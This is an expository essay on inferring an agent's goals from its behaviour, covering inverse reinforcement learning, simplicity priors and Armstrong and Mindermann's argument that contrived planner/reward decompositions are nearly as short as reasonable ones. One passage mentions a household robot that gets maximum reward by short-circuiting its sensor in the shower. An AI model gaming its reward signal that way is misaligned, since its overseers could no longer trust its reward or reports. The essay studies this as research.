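# Simplicity priors and contrived utility functions: inferring goals from behaviour

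## Policies, goals and description length

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists use utility functions to describe what a person, an animal or a machine is trying to achieve. Often they have to work backwards from behaviour to a utility function that would account for it. But any behaviour is the best possible behaviour for some utility function, because one can always write down a function that rewards exactly that behaviour and nothing else. Such a function does not explain the behaviour, even though it fits perfectly.

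Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that preferring simple utility functions to contrived ones is not enough on its own to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, later proposed weighing a goal's simplicity together with how rarely a random policy would achieve it as well as the agent does. Both use the same few definitions.

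### A robot, a lamp and two doors

Imagine a robot that starts each morning in a hallway with two doors, one of which has a charger behind it. The robot's sensor registers only a lamp, which shows red or green. The robot goes left or right. The run lasts ten mornings.

A policy, written π, is a rule that specifies which action a system takes after each possible history of observations and actions. "Left on green, right on red" is a policy, and so is a rule that also depends on the colours shown on earlier mornings. By the tenth morning the lamp can have shown any of 1,024 colour sequences, and over the whole run there are 2,046 situations (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) in which the policy must specify a door. A deterministic policy, which never chooses at random, is therefore a table of 2,046 lefts and rights.

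A reward function assigns a number at each step, say 1 for a morning on which the robot reaches the charger and 0 for any other. The utility is the sum of these rewards over the run, and the goal is the function U that assigns this total to each history. In many models, later rewards count for less, by a fixed discount factor per step. The beliefs, ζ, are the probabilities that an observer thinks the system assigns to its environment's possible responses. Suppose the robot believes that the charger is behind the left door with probability 0.9 when the lamp is green, and behind the right door with probability 0.9 when it is red. Over ten mornings, "left on green, right on red" has an expected utility of 9 and the opposite rule has 1. No policy has more than 9, so the first is optimal for this goal and these beliefs.

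Armstrong and Mindermann connect a goal with behaviour through a planner, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner therefore accounts for all the system's rationality and biases. A perfect planner returns an optimal policy. A worse one might return the policy of a system that forgets what the lamp showed yesterday, or favours the left door out of habit. A planner and a reward function that together produce the observed policy are a decomposition of that policy.

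The observer sees only which door the robot takes. A robot that avoids chargers and has the lamp's meaning backwards would make the same choices. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) make the general point in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that choices do not reveal a chooser's preferences unless its beliefs are known, or its beliefs unless its preferences are known.

### Goals and beliefs that fit any policy

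Here are two goals for which an arbitrary policy π is optimal, each with its proof.

Constant goal: U(h) = 0 for every history h. Every policy has expected utility 0, so none beats π.

The copying goal for a policy π is the utility function U_π, where U_π(h) = 1 if every action in the history h is one that π would take at that point, and 0 otherwise. Following π guarantees a utility of 1, which is the maximum, so no policy does better than π.

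Neither proof assumes anything about π, so both hold whether π is the policy of a chess master or of a broken lift. If π is sometimes random, the copying goal can accept any action that π takes with positive probability, and the proof still works. Armstrong and Mindermann use a step-by-step version, with a reward of 1 for the action that π picks in the current state and 0 for every other action. A planner that considers only the next reward can then reproduce π. The constant goal makes every policy optimal, whereas any departure from a deterministic π is suboptimal under its copying goal.

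The same construction works with beliefs. Suppose the robot's table of doors has no pattern. An observer can keep the robot's goal of reaching the charger and assume it believes that the charger will be behind exactly the doors it is going to pick, and that choosing any other door even once will cut the power permanently. Given those beliefs, the patternless policy is optimal. The construction needs only a goal with one good outcome and one bad one, plus beliefs on which π leads to the good outcome and any deviation leads to the bad one.

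McGregor and colleagues prove a version of this. In their framework, a single mathematical object represents both the goal and the beliefs, and a system is optimal if it maximises the probability of succeeding at least once. Every deterministic policy is the *only* optimal policy for some such object, for instance one in which the first deviation from the policy makes success impossible. A policy that randomises can never be the only optimal one, because the deterministic policies it mixes would do just as well. McGregor and colleagues suspect that explaining a real agent by such contrived beliefs would rarely, if ever, be fruitful. But their framework only separates consistent attributions from inconsistent ones, and the contrived ones are consistent.

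So "this system acts optimally for some goal" is true of everything, and someone who wants to learn from behaviour needs a stronger condition.

### Why people infer goals at all

In economics, inferring preferences from choices goes back to Paul Samuelson, who suggested in 1938 that economists define preferences by choices and drop any reference to mental states. The basic inference of this "revealed preference" approach, as given in Laffont's *Revelation of Preferences* (2018), is that a rational consumer must prefer the chosen bundle of goods to any cheaper one. The consumer could have afforded the cheaper bundle but didn't choose it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), economists have largely not adopted the radical part of Samuelson's proposal, and most now treat preferences as psychological. On that view, choices are still evidence about preferences,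 but the inference depends heavily on the assumption that the consumer is rational.

Computer scientists took up the problem as inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a good policy, while the inverse problem is to find the reward function from optimal behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) set out to solve it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, both to teach machines skills by demonstration and to find out what natural systems are optimising. Armstrong and Mindermann favour learning the reward function over simply imitating the demonstrator because a reward function is usually a much shorter and more robust description of a task than a policy is. It also carries over to new surroundings and lets the machine do better than the demonstrator.

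*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) gives the most general account, which it calls the intentional stance. One treats an object as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs. The alternatives are to calculate from physics, or to assume that the object works as its designer intended, as people do with an alarm clock. The intentional stance is often the only practical choice. In a typical chess position, perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves are worth considering, so assuming that the opponent wants to win rules out most of them.

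Dennett identified the problem with contrived goals early, using the example of a lectern. A lectern can be described as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, which correctly predicts that it will stay put. Dennett rejected this description because it gave the audience no predictive power they didn't already have. They knew the lectern would do nothing, and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

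That verdict on the lectern is surely right, but the reason for it seems to depend on the audience. Engineers can do without the intentional stance for a thermostat, and a sufficiently good physicist could do without it for people. Dennett replies that adopting the stance is optional, but whether it succeeds is objective. In his example, someone who predicted a stockbroker's every finger movement from physics would still miss that many other movements would have placed the same order. He also holds that the more ways a system has of sensing and acting, the fewer interpretations fit it, until only one is left in practice, though more than one always remains possible in principle. He does not provide a measure of how much attributing goals to a system gains over simply writing down its behaviour.

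### Ambiguity with and without known rationality

Even an observer who knows that the system plans perfectly, and who knows its environment, faces some ambiguity. Ng and Russell called it degeneracy, and they characterised the whole set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the theorem for an environment with finitely many states. Let R be the list of rewards, one for each state, let P_π hold the probabilities of moving from state to state under the policy, let P_a hold the same probabilities for action a, let I be the identity matrix, and let γ be the discount factor. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

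(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The factor (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward that the policy earns from each starting state. The inequality therefore means that taking another action once and then returning to the policy never increases this total. Setting R to zero, which is the constant goal again, satisfies the inequality in every environment.

Amin and Singh separate two kinds of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity arises because the same goal can be written as different reward functions. For example, rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) for four states lead to the same behaviour as (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), which is the first list with 1 subtracted and the result divided by 3. Experimental ambiguity arises because the observer has seen too little. A robot that goes left in one building may be heading for the charger or for the window next to it, and observing it in more buildings helps to distinguish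 the two. An experimenter who can choose any dynamics for a fixed set of states and actions can remove experimental ambiguity completely, using a number of environments that grows only logarithmically. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch have a related result for agents whose objective includes a bonus for keeping their choices random. For these agents, observing behaviour under the same reward with two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, resolves the ambiguity.

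No series of experiments can exclude the constant goal, since an indifferent agent may do anything, including what the observer saw. Amin and Singh count this ambiguity as representational, and they define an algorithm as successful if it finds the reward function, up to rescaling and shifting, whenever the true one is not constant. This is sensible for an engineer, but it rules out the constant goal by assumption and leaves unaddressed whether a system has any goal at all.

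The kind of ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann describe appears when the observer no longer knows how well the system plans. Suppose the robot walks away from the charger in every building. It may avoid chargers and plan well, or it may seek chargers and have a planner that always picks the worst door. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in every building anyone could construct, so further experiments cannot tell them apart. Because the two goals are opposites, acting on the wrong one would do the robot about as much harm as possible.

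In practice, researchers fix the planner in advance. According to AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), most algorithms assume optimal behaviour or one of two standard variants of it, and all three treat the person as optimal apart from some noise. Human errors, however, are systematic. People discount the near future too steeply, dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and forget things, so an algorithm that allows only for noise will infer a preference from a habitual mistake.

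### Measuring simplicity

A watch that shows one o'clock may be right, or it may be three o'clock and the watch two hours slow. Both explanations fit the dial, but people readily assume the first because it is simpler. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) use this example in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* to show how much ordinary reasoning relies on simplicity. Inferring a goal and a planner from behaviour is roughly like inferring the time and the watch's error from the dial, since each problem gives one equation with two unknowns. Using simplicity to infer goals therefore requires a measure of it that applies to goals, planners and policies alike.

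The standard choice is Kolmogorov complexity, or description length. The description length K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs x. Rathmanner and Hutter compare a number made of one thousand 9s with a random number of a thousand digits. A one-line loop prints the first, but a program for the second has to contain all its digits, which take about 3,300 bits. In the same way, a very short program can fill the robot's table of 2,046 entries by following the rule "left on green, right on red", but fewer than one table in 500 has a program at least ten bits shorter than the table itself. No algorithm can compute K exactly for every object, though any compression program gives an upper limit.

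K depends on the programming language, but only to a limited extent. A program written in language A can run in language B if an interpreter for A is put in front of it, so for any object, K in B exceeds K in A by at most the length of that interpreter. If the interpreters in both directions take 1,000 bits each, changing the language can shift the difference in length between two goals by at most 2,000 bits. A goal that is 10,000 bits shorter than another therefore stays shorter, while a difference of 50 bits may be due only to the choice of language.

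There is also no limit on how long the interpreter can be. For any object, however complex, someone can build a language in which its program is one bit long. Theorists exclude such languages by asking for a "natural" one, which isn't designed to give particular objects short programs, but Rathmanner and Hutter concede that nobody has a rigorous definition of "natural". Armstrong and Mindermann make the same assumption but call the language "reasonable". The assumption seems harmless when descriptions differ greatly in length, but less so when comparing goals that all have short descriptions.

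Before looking at any behaviour, a simplicity prior gives an object of description length K a weight of about 2^(−K). A goal that takes 20 bits to describe gets 2^(−20), roughly one in a million, and a goal that takes 30 bits gets roughly one in a billion. Each extra bit halves the weight, so the first goal starts out 1,024 times as probable as the second. The formula comes from choosing a computer's program by coin flips, an idea that Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* traces to Ray Solomonoff. The chance that the flips spell out one particular 20-bit program is 2^(−20). Solomonoff's prior adds up the chances of all the programs that produce the object, and the shortest program contributes most.

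It is unclear whether preferring simple goals removes the contrived ones. The preference looks promising for the robot, because "reach the charger" is short, while the copying goal of a patternless policy has to contain some 2,000 bits of lefts and rights. However, "every outcome is worth zero" is shorter than either, and a real system's policy has some pattern but takes more than a single line to write.

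## Why contrived explanations are among the shortest

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the environment: its possible states, the available actions, and the probability that an action in one state leads to another. The observer also knows the complete policy, so watching the system for longer would add nothing. Only the planner and the reward function are unknown.

In their model, a policy picks one definite action in each state, and a reward function R gives every pair of state and action a number between −1 and 1. A state can include the whole history up to that point, so actions and rewards can depend on the past. Each of the robot's 2,046 situations therefore counts as one state. A planner p and a reward function R form a decomposition (p, R) of the policy π if p(R) = π.

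### Any goal fits any policy

Their opening theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner turns R into π. The proof takes one line, because a planner can return π whatever reward function it receives. The observed policy therefore doesn't rule out any reward function. A robot that reaches its charger on nine mornings out of ten may want to charge, to stay away from chargers, or to spend as much time as possible in the hallway.

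The situation is very different if the observer fixes the planner, for example by assuming that the system is rational except for a known kind of randomness in its choices. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates the result that the system's behaviour then determines its reward for each state and action, up to a "shaping" term. This term adds a bonus that depends on the current state and subtracts the discounted bonus expected in the next state. Along any path, all the bonuses cancel except the one for the starting state, so they don't affect what the system should do.

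An observer who is unsure about the planner can try to average over the possibilities. The probability of the policy given a reward function is then

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners. This has no value until someone supplies P(p), the probability of each planner before any observation. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, draw the practical conclusion that a method for inferring rewards must either assume a planner or learn from examples of behaviour with known rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's argument that one can't derive what ought to be from what is. Here behaviour is the "is", the goal is the "ought", and the planner is the missing premise.

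Suppose this ambiguity leaves a machine unable to determine the goal of the system it acts for. The machine's regret is the expected utility it loses, measured by the true goal, by not following the best policy for that goal. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved that whatever policy the machine follows, there is some goal for which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have for any goal.

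The proof compares a goal with its reverse. Suppose a machine takes over the robot's choice of doors. If the robot's goal is to reach the charger, the best policy has an expected utility of 9 and the worst has 1, so a machine whose policy has an expected utility of G has a regret of 9 − G. If the robot's goal is to avoid the charger, the same machine has a regret of G − 1. The two regrets add up to 8 for every G, so at least one of them is 4 or more. Choosing doors at random gives a regret of 4 under either goal, while acting on one goal gives 0 if that goal is right and 8 if it is wrong. Applying the same argument to the goal with the largest difference in expected utility between its best and worst policies gives the general bound.

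Everitt and colleagues studied learners whose reward signal may be wrong, such as a household robot that discovers it can get the maximum reward reading by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its sensor. Armstrong and Mindermann treat behaviour as the distorted signal and the planner as the source of the distortion. One of their conference reviewers thought this took little work and recommended putting more emphasis on their results about simplicity.

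The reviewer had a point, because the bound covers only the worst case. A machine with good reason to assign the reversed goal a low probability could act on the more likely goal and expect little regret. In other areas of learning, a simplicity prior often provides such a reason. Any sequence of observations has infinitely many possible continuations, yet a preference for simple rules leads to good predictions. One might hope the same preference would pick out sensible combinations of planner and goal.

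### Three contrived decompositions

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three decompositions for any policy π. They write −p for the reverse of a planner p. Given a reward function R, −p produces the policy that p would produce for −R, so −p(R) = p(−R).

- The indifferent planner with the constant goal, (p_π, 0). The indifferent planner returns π for every reward function, so it returns π for a reward of zero everywhere.
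- The greedy planner with the copying goal, (p_g, R_π). The greedy planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, which under the step-by-step copying goal R_π is always π's action.
- The anti-greedy planner with the reversed copying goal, (−p_g, −R_π). The reward is now −1 for π's action and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward. That is again π's action.

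With the indifferent planner, the robot goes left on green and right on red but wants nothing. With the greedy planner, it wants to do this for its own sake. With the anti-greedy planner, it hates doing this and always does what it hates. The charger is not part of any of these explanations.

Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, an informal version of the argument, describes this as moving complexity around. The indifferent planner contains all the information about the behaviour, whereas with the greedy planner the goal contains it. A simplicity prior on decompositions measures their total complexity, which hardly changes.

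### Counting the bits

The proof uses six operations on planners, reward functions and policies. The table gives invented figures for how much extra program text each operation might need in an ordinary programming language.

| Operation | What it does | Invented cost (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | attaches the constant goal to a planner: p becomes (p, 0) | 10 |
| f₂ | attaches the greedy planner to a reward function: R becomes (p_g, R) | 80 |
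| f₃ | runs a planner on its reward function: (p, R) becomes the policy p(R) | 20 |
| f₄ | reverses both parts: (p, R) becomes (−p, −R) | 40 |
| f₅ | turns a policy into its indifferent planner: π becomes p_π | 30 |
| f₆ | turns a policy into its copying goal: π becomes R_π | 60 |

Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without giving figures, that any reasonable language can express all six briefly. The greedy planner, for example, needs only a loop over the actions, a comparison, and somewhere to store the best action so far.

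Chaining these operations turns any decomposition of π into each of the contrived ones. Running the planner on its reward function (f₃) gives the policy. Turning the policy into an indifferent planner (f₅) and attaching the constant goal (f₁) gives (p_π, 0). Turning the policy into its copying goal (f₆) and attaching the greedy planner (f₂) gives (p_g, R_π). Reversing both parts of that pair (f₄) gives (−p_g, −R_π). Armstrong and Mindermann call these three chains F₁, F₂ and F₃, and they add F₄, the reversal f₄ on its own.

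The *F-complexity* of a programming language is the most that any of these four transformations can add to the description length of any decomposition:

max [K(Fᵢ(p, R)) − K(p, R)],

where the maximum is over all decompositions and all four transformations. It can't be negative, because reversing a decomposition twice restores the original. If one reversal makes the description shorter, the next makes it longer by the same amount. A language is *c-reasonable* if its F-complexity is at most c bits. With the invented costs, the four transformations add at most 60, 160, 200 and 40 bits, so the language is 200-reasonable.

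In a c-reasonable language, all three contrived decompositions are within c bits of the shortest decomposition of π (Proposition 7). This is because applying F₁, F₂ and F₃ to the shortest decomposition produces the three contrived ones, and by the definition of c-reasonable, each of these is at most c bits longer than the shortest.

Suppose the shortest program for some person's policy has 1,000,000 bits (another invented figure). No decomposition can be shorter than 999,980 bits, because adding the 20 bits of f₃ would then give a program for the policy with fewer than 1,000,000 bits. Built from the policy's shortest program, the indifferent planner with the constant goal takes at most 1,000,040 bits, the greedy planner with the copying goal at most 1,000,140, and the reversed version of the greedy pair at most 1,000,180. Each of these contrived decompositions is therefore at most 200 bits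 longer than the shortest possible one, a very small difference in a program of about a million bits.

A simplicity prior halves the weight with each extra bit, so even small differences in length can matter. If the decomposition that people would endorse were the shortest possible, at 999,980 bits, it could be 60 bits shorter than the contrived one, which pairs the indifferent planner with the constant goal. The prior would then favour the endorsed decomposition by 2⁶⁰ to one, or about a billion billion to one, and Proposition 7 would still be true. But if the endorsed decomposition takes 1,005,000 bits, the prior favours the contrived one by at least 2^4,960 to one. The proposition shows that the endorsed decomposition can be at most c bits shorter than the contrived one, but not which of the two is shorter, so it does not by itself show that a simplicity prior picks a contrived goal.

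The same reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann also complained about the constant in the submitted version and asked for upper limits on it. If the constant is large, being "among the simplest" means little, because the number of programs grows exponentially with their length. The published version defines its terms more cleanly but still gives no number, and describes a reasonable language as one whose c "we feel is intuitively low enough". This seems fair for languages that people actually use, in which all six operations take a few lines, but it means the result can't settle differences of a few dozen bits.

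### Reversing both the planner and the goal

Proposition 8 concerns the endorsed decomposition itself. If (p, R) is a decomposition of π, then so is (−p, −R), because the two minus signs cancel. In a c-reasonable language, their description lengths differ by at most c bits, since f₄ maps each to the other.

Any account on which a person wants certain things and pursues them with certain biases therefore has a counterpart of about the same length, on which the person wants the exact opposite and pursues it in the most self-defeating way. As with the robot that walks away from the charger, no observation of the person's behaviour can show which account is correct.

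Proposition 8 doesn't establish which of the two is shorter. Reversing a goal might add the 40 bits in the table, which would make the reversed goal about a trillion times less probable under a simplicity prior. It might also add nothing, for instance if the planner's program has an instruction to find the highest value and swapping one word for another of equal length makes it find the lowest. Because these differences are so small, an observer who rejects the reversed goal on grounds of simplicity is relying on the details of a programming language that nobody chose for that purpose.

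In physics this ambiguity would be harmless. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a companion post, considers two theories that make the same predictions about everything. No data can change their relative probability, but that probability doesn't matter in practice because either theory works for prediction. The same is true of the two accounts if a machine only has to predict a person. The difference between them matters when the machine uses the goal to decide what to do for that person, which is usually the reason for inferring it.

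### Counting computing time

Description length doesn't include how long a program takes to run, and the copying goal looks inefficient to compute. The greedy planner must calculate the reward of every available action to find the highest, and each calculation runs π once. With 1,000 possible actions, the planner does 1,000 times as much computation as the policy it is reproducing. A measure of simplicity that also counted computing time might exclude the copying goal.

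Armstrong and Mindermann consider two such measures in an appendix. Both add the lengths of the planner's program and the reward function's program. Kt then adds the logarithm of the time the two programs take to produce the behaviour, while KT adds the time itself. Neither measure puts the indifferent planner with the constant goal at a disadvantage, because that planner never uses the reward function and so runs about as fast as π.

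Under Kt, the greedy planner's wasted work adds little complexity, since doing 1,000 times the work adds only about ten bits. Under KT, it could add far more. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid this penalty by letting planners read the program of a reward function instead of only querying its values. A greedy planner can then check whether that program has the form "run π, and return 1 if the action matches". If it does, the planner runs π once and takes the resulting action. Otherwise, it compares all the actions as before. This shortcut doesn't change which policy the planner returns for any reward function. It was plainly built to rescue the copying goal, but it is short, and a prior that considers all programs has to include it.

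Other repairs fail for simpler reasons. Penalising only complicated goals favours the constant goal, and penalising only complicated planners favours the copying goal. Requiring the planner and the goal to be about equally complicated excludes all three contrived decompositions, but not mixtures of them. For example, the robot might be indifferent on odd mornings and follow its copying goal on even ones, which divides the information roughly equally between planner and goal. Armstrong and Mindermann suspect that similar tricks work against many other measures, and conclude that no form of simplicity seems to be enough, though they have proofs for only a few measures. Rohin Shah, an AI researcher who introduced a repost of Armstrong's informal version of the argument, was more careful. He thought the argument suggested that machine learning's many ways of penalising complicated models would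 fail too, but that the proof does not clearly extend to them.

Excluding known wrong goals one by one doesn't help much either. A commenter on that post pointed out that seeing someone once use a kitchen knife to make a sandwich, when they could have stabbed themselves with it, is enough to reject the reversed goal. Armstrong agreed that rejecting any particular goal takes at most one bit of information. But a great many other goals are also simpler than the right one, and excluding them all would amount to specifying the right one by hand.

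### What the policy leaves out

That reply assumes that the right goal and planner together take considerably more bits to describe than the policy does. Armstrong and Mindermann state this as Conjecture 9, which says that the description length of a reasonable decomposition of a human policy is not close to the minimum. By "reasonable" they mean compatible with human judgements about rationality. They don't try to prove the conjecture, and they note that anyone who could formally define "reasonable" would probably have solved the whole problem.

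Their main argument is that a reasonable decomposition contains more information than the behaviour alone. It also determines how far the person falls short in every situation, which is the gap between what the person's policy achieves and what the best policy for the same goal would achieve. In the contrived decompositions this gap is trivial. The indifferent and greedy planners never fall short, and the anti-greedy planner falls short by exactly one unit at every step. For a real person with biases, the gap is different in nearly every situation. A program for the reasonable decomposition must therefore be about as long as a program that outputs both the policy and the full table of gaps. Whether that is much longer than a program for the policy alone depends on whether some short procedure can calculate the gaps from the policy.

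In the submitted version, this was an assumption of a theorem, which required the policy and the errors together to take more bits than the policy alone, by more than five times the constant. The reviewer called the assumption strong and unjustified, and the factor of five contrived, but found Armstrong and Mindermann's explanation convincing after reading their response.

Their longest example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a person's judgement. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), showed six products to 55 business students. They asked the students whether they would buy each product for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the highest price they would pay. The answers could lead to a real purchase. Students with numbers above the median offered between 57 and 107 percent more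 than the others. For a cordless keyboard, the 20 percent of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average, and the 20 percent with the lowest offered $16.

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a decomposition has to specify how strong the anchoring bias is in each case, so knowing about anchoring in general isn't enough. The strength does vary, and *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, found a large effect on average but a smaller one, or none, when people merely come across a number in passing. Armstrong and Mindermann ask why the bias appears to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, but the correlations between social security number and price were 0.42 for chocolate and 0.33 for wine, and with 55 students a difference of that size could easily be chance.

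These numbers alone don't support the conjecture, because the policy already contains them. A complete policy specifies what a student would offer for the keyboard after seeing any number, but not what the keyboard is really worth to that student. One student's policy might include an offer of $16 after a low number and $56 after a high one, with neither marked as the undistorted offer. Ariely and colleagues doubted that the students had any fixed valuation for the anchor to distort. Nearly all the students valued the keyboard above a trackball, so they knew how the products ranked, but apparently not what any product was worth.

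Armstrong gives an artificial example in which such a label is clearly missing. An agent keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a button marked X, and then it presses a different one. Pressing X again switches it back, and that is the agent's entire algorithm. Pressing X may be the equivalent of coercive brain surgery, which makes the agent act against its unchanged wishes. It may instead remove a constraint that stopped the agent from doing what it already wanted, or it may change what the agent enjoys. The agent has a different goal under each interpretation, and an observer who knows the complete algorithm still has to choose between them.

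Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that such choices depend on who makes them and in what circumstances. They cite Joan Miller's 1984 finding that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Within one culture, people disagree about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between lotteries in which many people's preferences violate a standard axiom of rational choice. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave participants arguments for one of the answers, some changed their minds about what was rational. The order of survey questions also affects the values people report. So a particular decomposition of someone's policy also carries information about the culture and personality of the person who chose that decomposition, and about how they were asked.

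This shows that a *particular* reasonable decomposition needs extra bits, but it is weaker evidence that reasonable decompositions as a group are at a disadvantage. Suppose there are 1,024 of them, and it takes ten bits to specify one. Each then has 1/1,024 of the weight it would have if it were the only one, but together they have the same weight as that single decomposition would. If any of them would be acceptable, disagreement between the judges doesn't reduce the group's weight. The bits needed to define what makes a decomposition reasonable would count against the whole group.

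Armstrong and Mindermann argue that no short procedure leads from behaviour to goals mostly by pointing to past failures to find one. Philosophers have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding such a procedure. Revealed preference, the most explicit attempt, implies that anyone who fails at something they could have achieved wanted to fail. People judge each other's mistakes quickly and with a fair amount of agreement, but this doesn't show that a short procedure exists, because the same is true of other social skills that have proved very hard to write down as an algorithm. Armstrong and Mindermann call the long failure indicative but not a proof. That is about right, because a short program can be extremely hard to find, so the failure to find one is only modest evidence that none exists.

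The conjecture is plausible, but it rests on qualitative arguments, and Daniel Kokotajlo has disputed it in a reply to the paper. The result about reversed goals does not depend on the conjecture. Even if the reasonable decomposition were the shortest, its reverse would be at most c bits longer.

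## Objections to the impossibility argument

Daniel Kokotajlo accepts that the contrived decompositions exist and are nearly as short as any decomposition can be. He disputes Conjecture 9, that the reasonable decomposition is considerably longer. He also argues that the same reasoning would stop simplicity from finding the laws of physics, so it must be flawed. Armstrong replied at length in the comments.

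### What the shortest program for a policy contains

Nobody knows what the shortest program for a person's policy looks like. It may run the reasonable planner on the reasonable goal, a possibility Kokotajlo calls the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the contrived decompositions contain the reasonable one. The indifferent planner, for example, needs a program for the policy, and the shortest such program contains the person's planner and goal. Anyone who tried decompositions in order of length would therefore find the reasonable one first.

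A simple goal's lead over the contrived ones would be small, at most 60 bits with the invented figures used earlier. It could be much smaller, because a contrived decomposition may have a shorter description than the one built from the policy. Observing more behaviour wouldn't widen the lead. One commenter expected a long record to make a simple goal far shorter than the contrived ones, but Kokotajlo pointed out that a contrived decomposition can use the same short program for the behaviour.

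Proposition 7 leaves the hypothesis open, so Kokotajlo turns to the arguments for Conjecture 9. He thinks the complexity of human biases is at best half an argument, because what matters is how complex the biases are relative to the policy. The policy is complicated too, since a huge, messy neural network in a varied environment produces it.

It is harder to judge the argument that a reasonable decomposition contains more information than the policy. Armstrong restated it in *Preferences and biases, the information argument* and then illustrated it in *toy model of preference bias and extra information*, with a person bidding for chocolate. An announcer mentions either 60 or 0, then offers milk chocolate, described as sweet, or dark chocolate, described as sour. The person bids €50 for milk chocolate after hearing 60 and €30 after hearing 0. For dark chocolate, the bids are €40 and €20.

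The number moves each bid by €10. That could be anchoring bias, or the person could enjoy naming prices close to numbers they have just heard. The bids are also €10 higher for milk chocolate, which has three possible explanations. The person may prefer milk chocolate. They may prefer dark chocolate by the same margin but have a bias that adds €10 for a pleasant word and subtracts €10 for an unpleasant one. Or they may prefer dark chocolate but get more enjoyment from anything with a pleasant description. Two explanations for the first pattern and three for the second give six decompositions of the same policy. Specifying one of them takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of information that isn't in the policy.

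But the figure of 2.6 bits assumes that all six entries in the list are equally likely. If the reasonable decomposition is the shortest, the instruction "take the shortest" is enough to specify it, and that instruction is the same length whether the list has six entries or six million. Kokotajlo makes the general point that every way of generating a policy contains information that the policy lacks, since there is always more than one way. This extra information doesn't always add length, because the shortest program for a policy contains it too and would otherwise have to be longer than itself.

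Armstrong replied with a comparison to compressed files. A file that unpacks into a picture and a blank image must be smaller than one that unpacks into the same picture and a second, detailed picture, provided that the second picture is at least partly independent of the first. The first picture stands for the policy, and the other image stands for the table of how far the person falls short in each situation. In the contrived decompositions, this table is blank or nearly blank.

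This is correct, but it depends on the proviso. If Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true, the shortest program for the policy already contains the planner and the goal, and using them to calculate the shortfalls takes little extra code. Kokotajlo objected that the comparison assumed his hypothesis was false. Armstrong agreed that a simple route from policy to biases might exist, but said that nobody had found one and took this as evidence against it.

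Centuries of failure by philosophers and economists are weak evidence, because they are about what one would expect whether or not the hypothesis is true. The hypothesis implies a method that is easy to state but impossible to carry out: go through all programs in order of length until one outputs the policy, then read off its planner and goal. The search would take far too long, and some of the programs would never stop running. Physicists don't search for laws this way either, as Kokotajlo notes, and physics is also unfinished.

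One commenter made a counting argument. Suppose that N decompositions are about as long as the reasonable one, where N is very large. If reasonableness is unrelated to length, the reasonable one has about a 1/N chance of being the shortest. Kokotajlo replied that similar length is not equal length, and that a rival made by adding a twist to the reasonable decomposition will be longer than it. But there may be many rivals that aren't built from the reasonable decomposition, and his reply doesn't cover those. The counting argument is also incomplete, because it assumes that length and reasonableness are unrelated, which contradicts Kokotajlo's hypothesis.

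Kokotajlo doesn't believe the hypothesis, partly because description length ignores running time. A short program could simulate a universe with simple laws until its inhabitants, who simulate ours, write out one person's policy in large letters, and then read the letters. That program might be shorter than any description of the person's mind. He suspects that a speed prior, which also counts computing time, would suit a finite mind better. Armstrong pointed to the paper's appendix on computing time, but the appendix shows only that the contrived decompositions remain simple even when computing time counts, so a version of the hypothesis for speed priors remains open as well. The commenter who made the counting argument was hardly more hopeful about speed priors than about ordinary ones.

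### Laws and initial conditions

Physicists explain events with laws L and initial conditions C, such that L(C) = E, where E is everything that happens. Kokotajlo constructs contrived pairs for E like those constructed for a policy. In one, the world starts as an empty void and the only law is that the events E happen. In another, the initial conditions are the whole history E and the laws do nothing. Both pairs can be written using the shortest program for E, so both are nearly as short as the shortest pair.

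The arguments for Conjecture 9 also apply to the laws of physics. The true laws are complicated, they contain information that the history of the world does not, and physicists have looked for them for a long time without finishing. If these arguments show that we can't use simplicity to infer a person's goal, they should also show that we can't use it to infer the laws of physics. Kokotajlo expects few philosophers of science to accept that conclusion.

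Kokotajlo and Armstrong both assume that preferring simpler theories works in physics, and they disagree over whether inferring goals from behaviour is relevantly similar. *Occam's Razor* (2016, updated April 2026), a set of notes, grants that people prefer simpler theories but doubts that there is any good reason to. On that view, the analogy with physics shows only that the search for physical laws and the search for goals are both in trouble.

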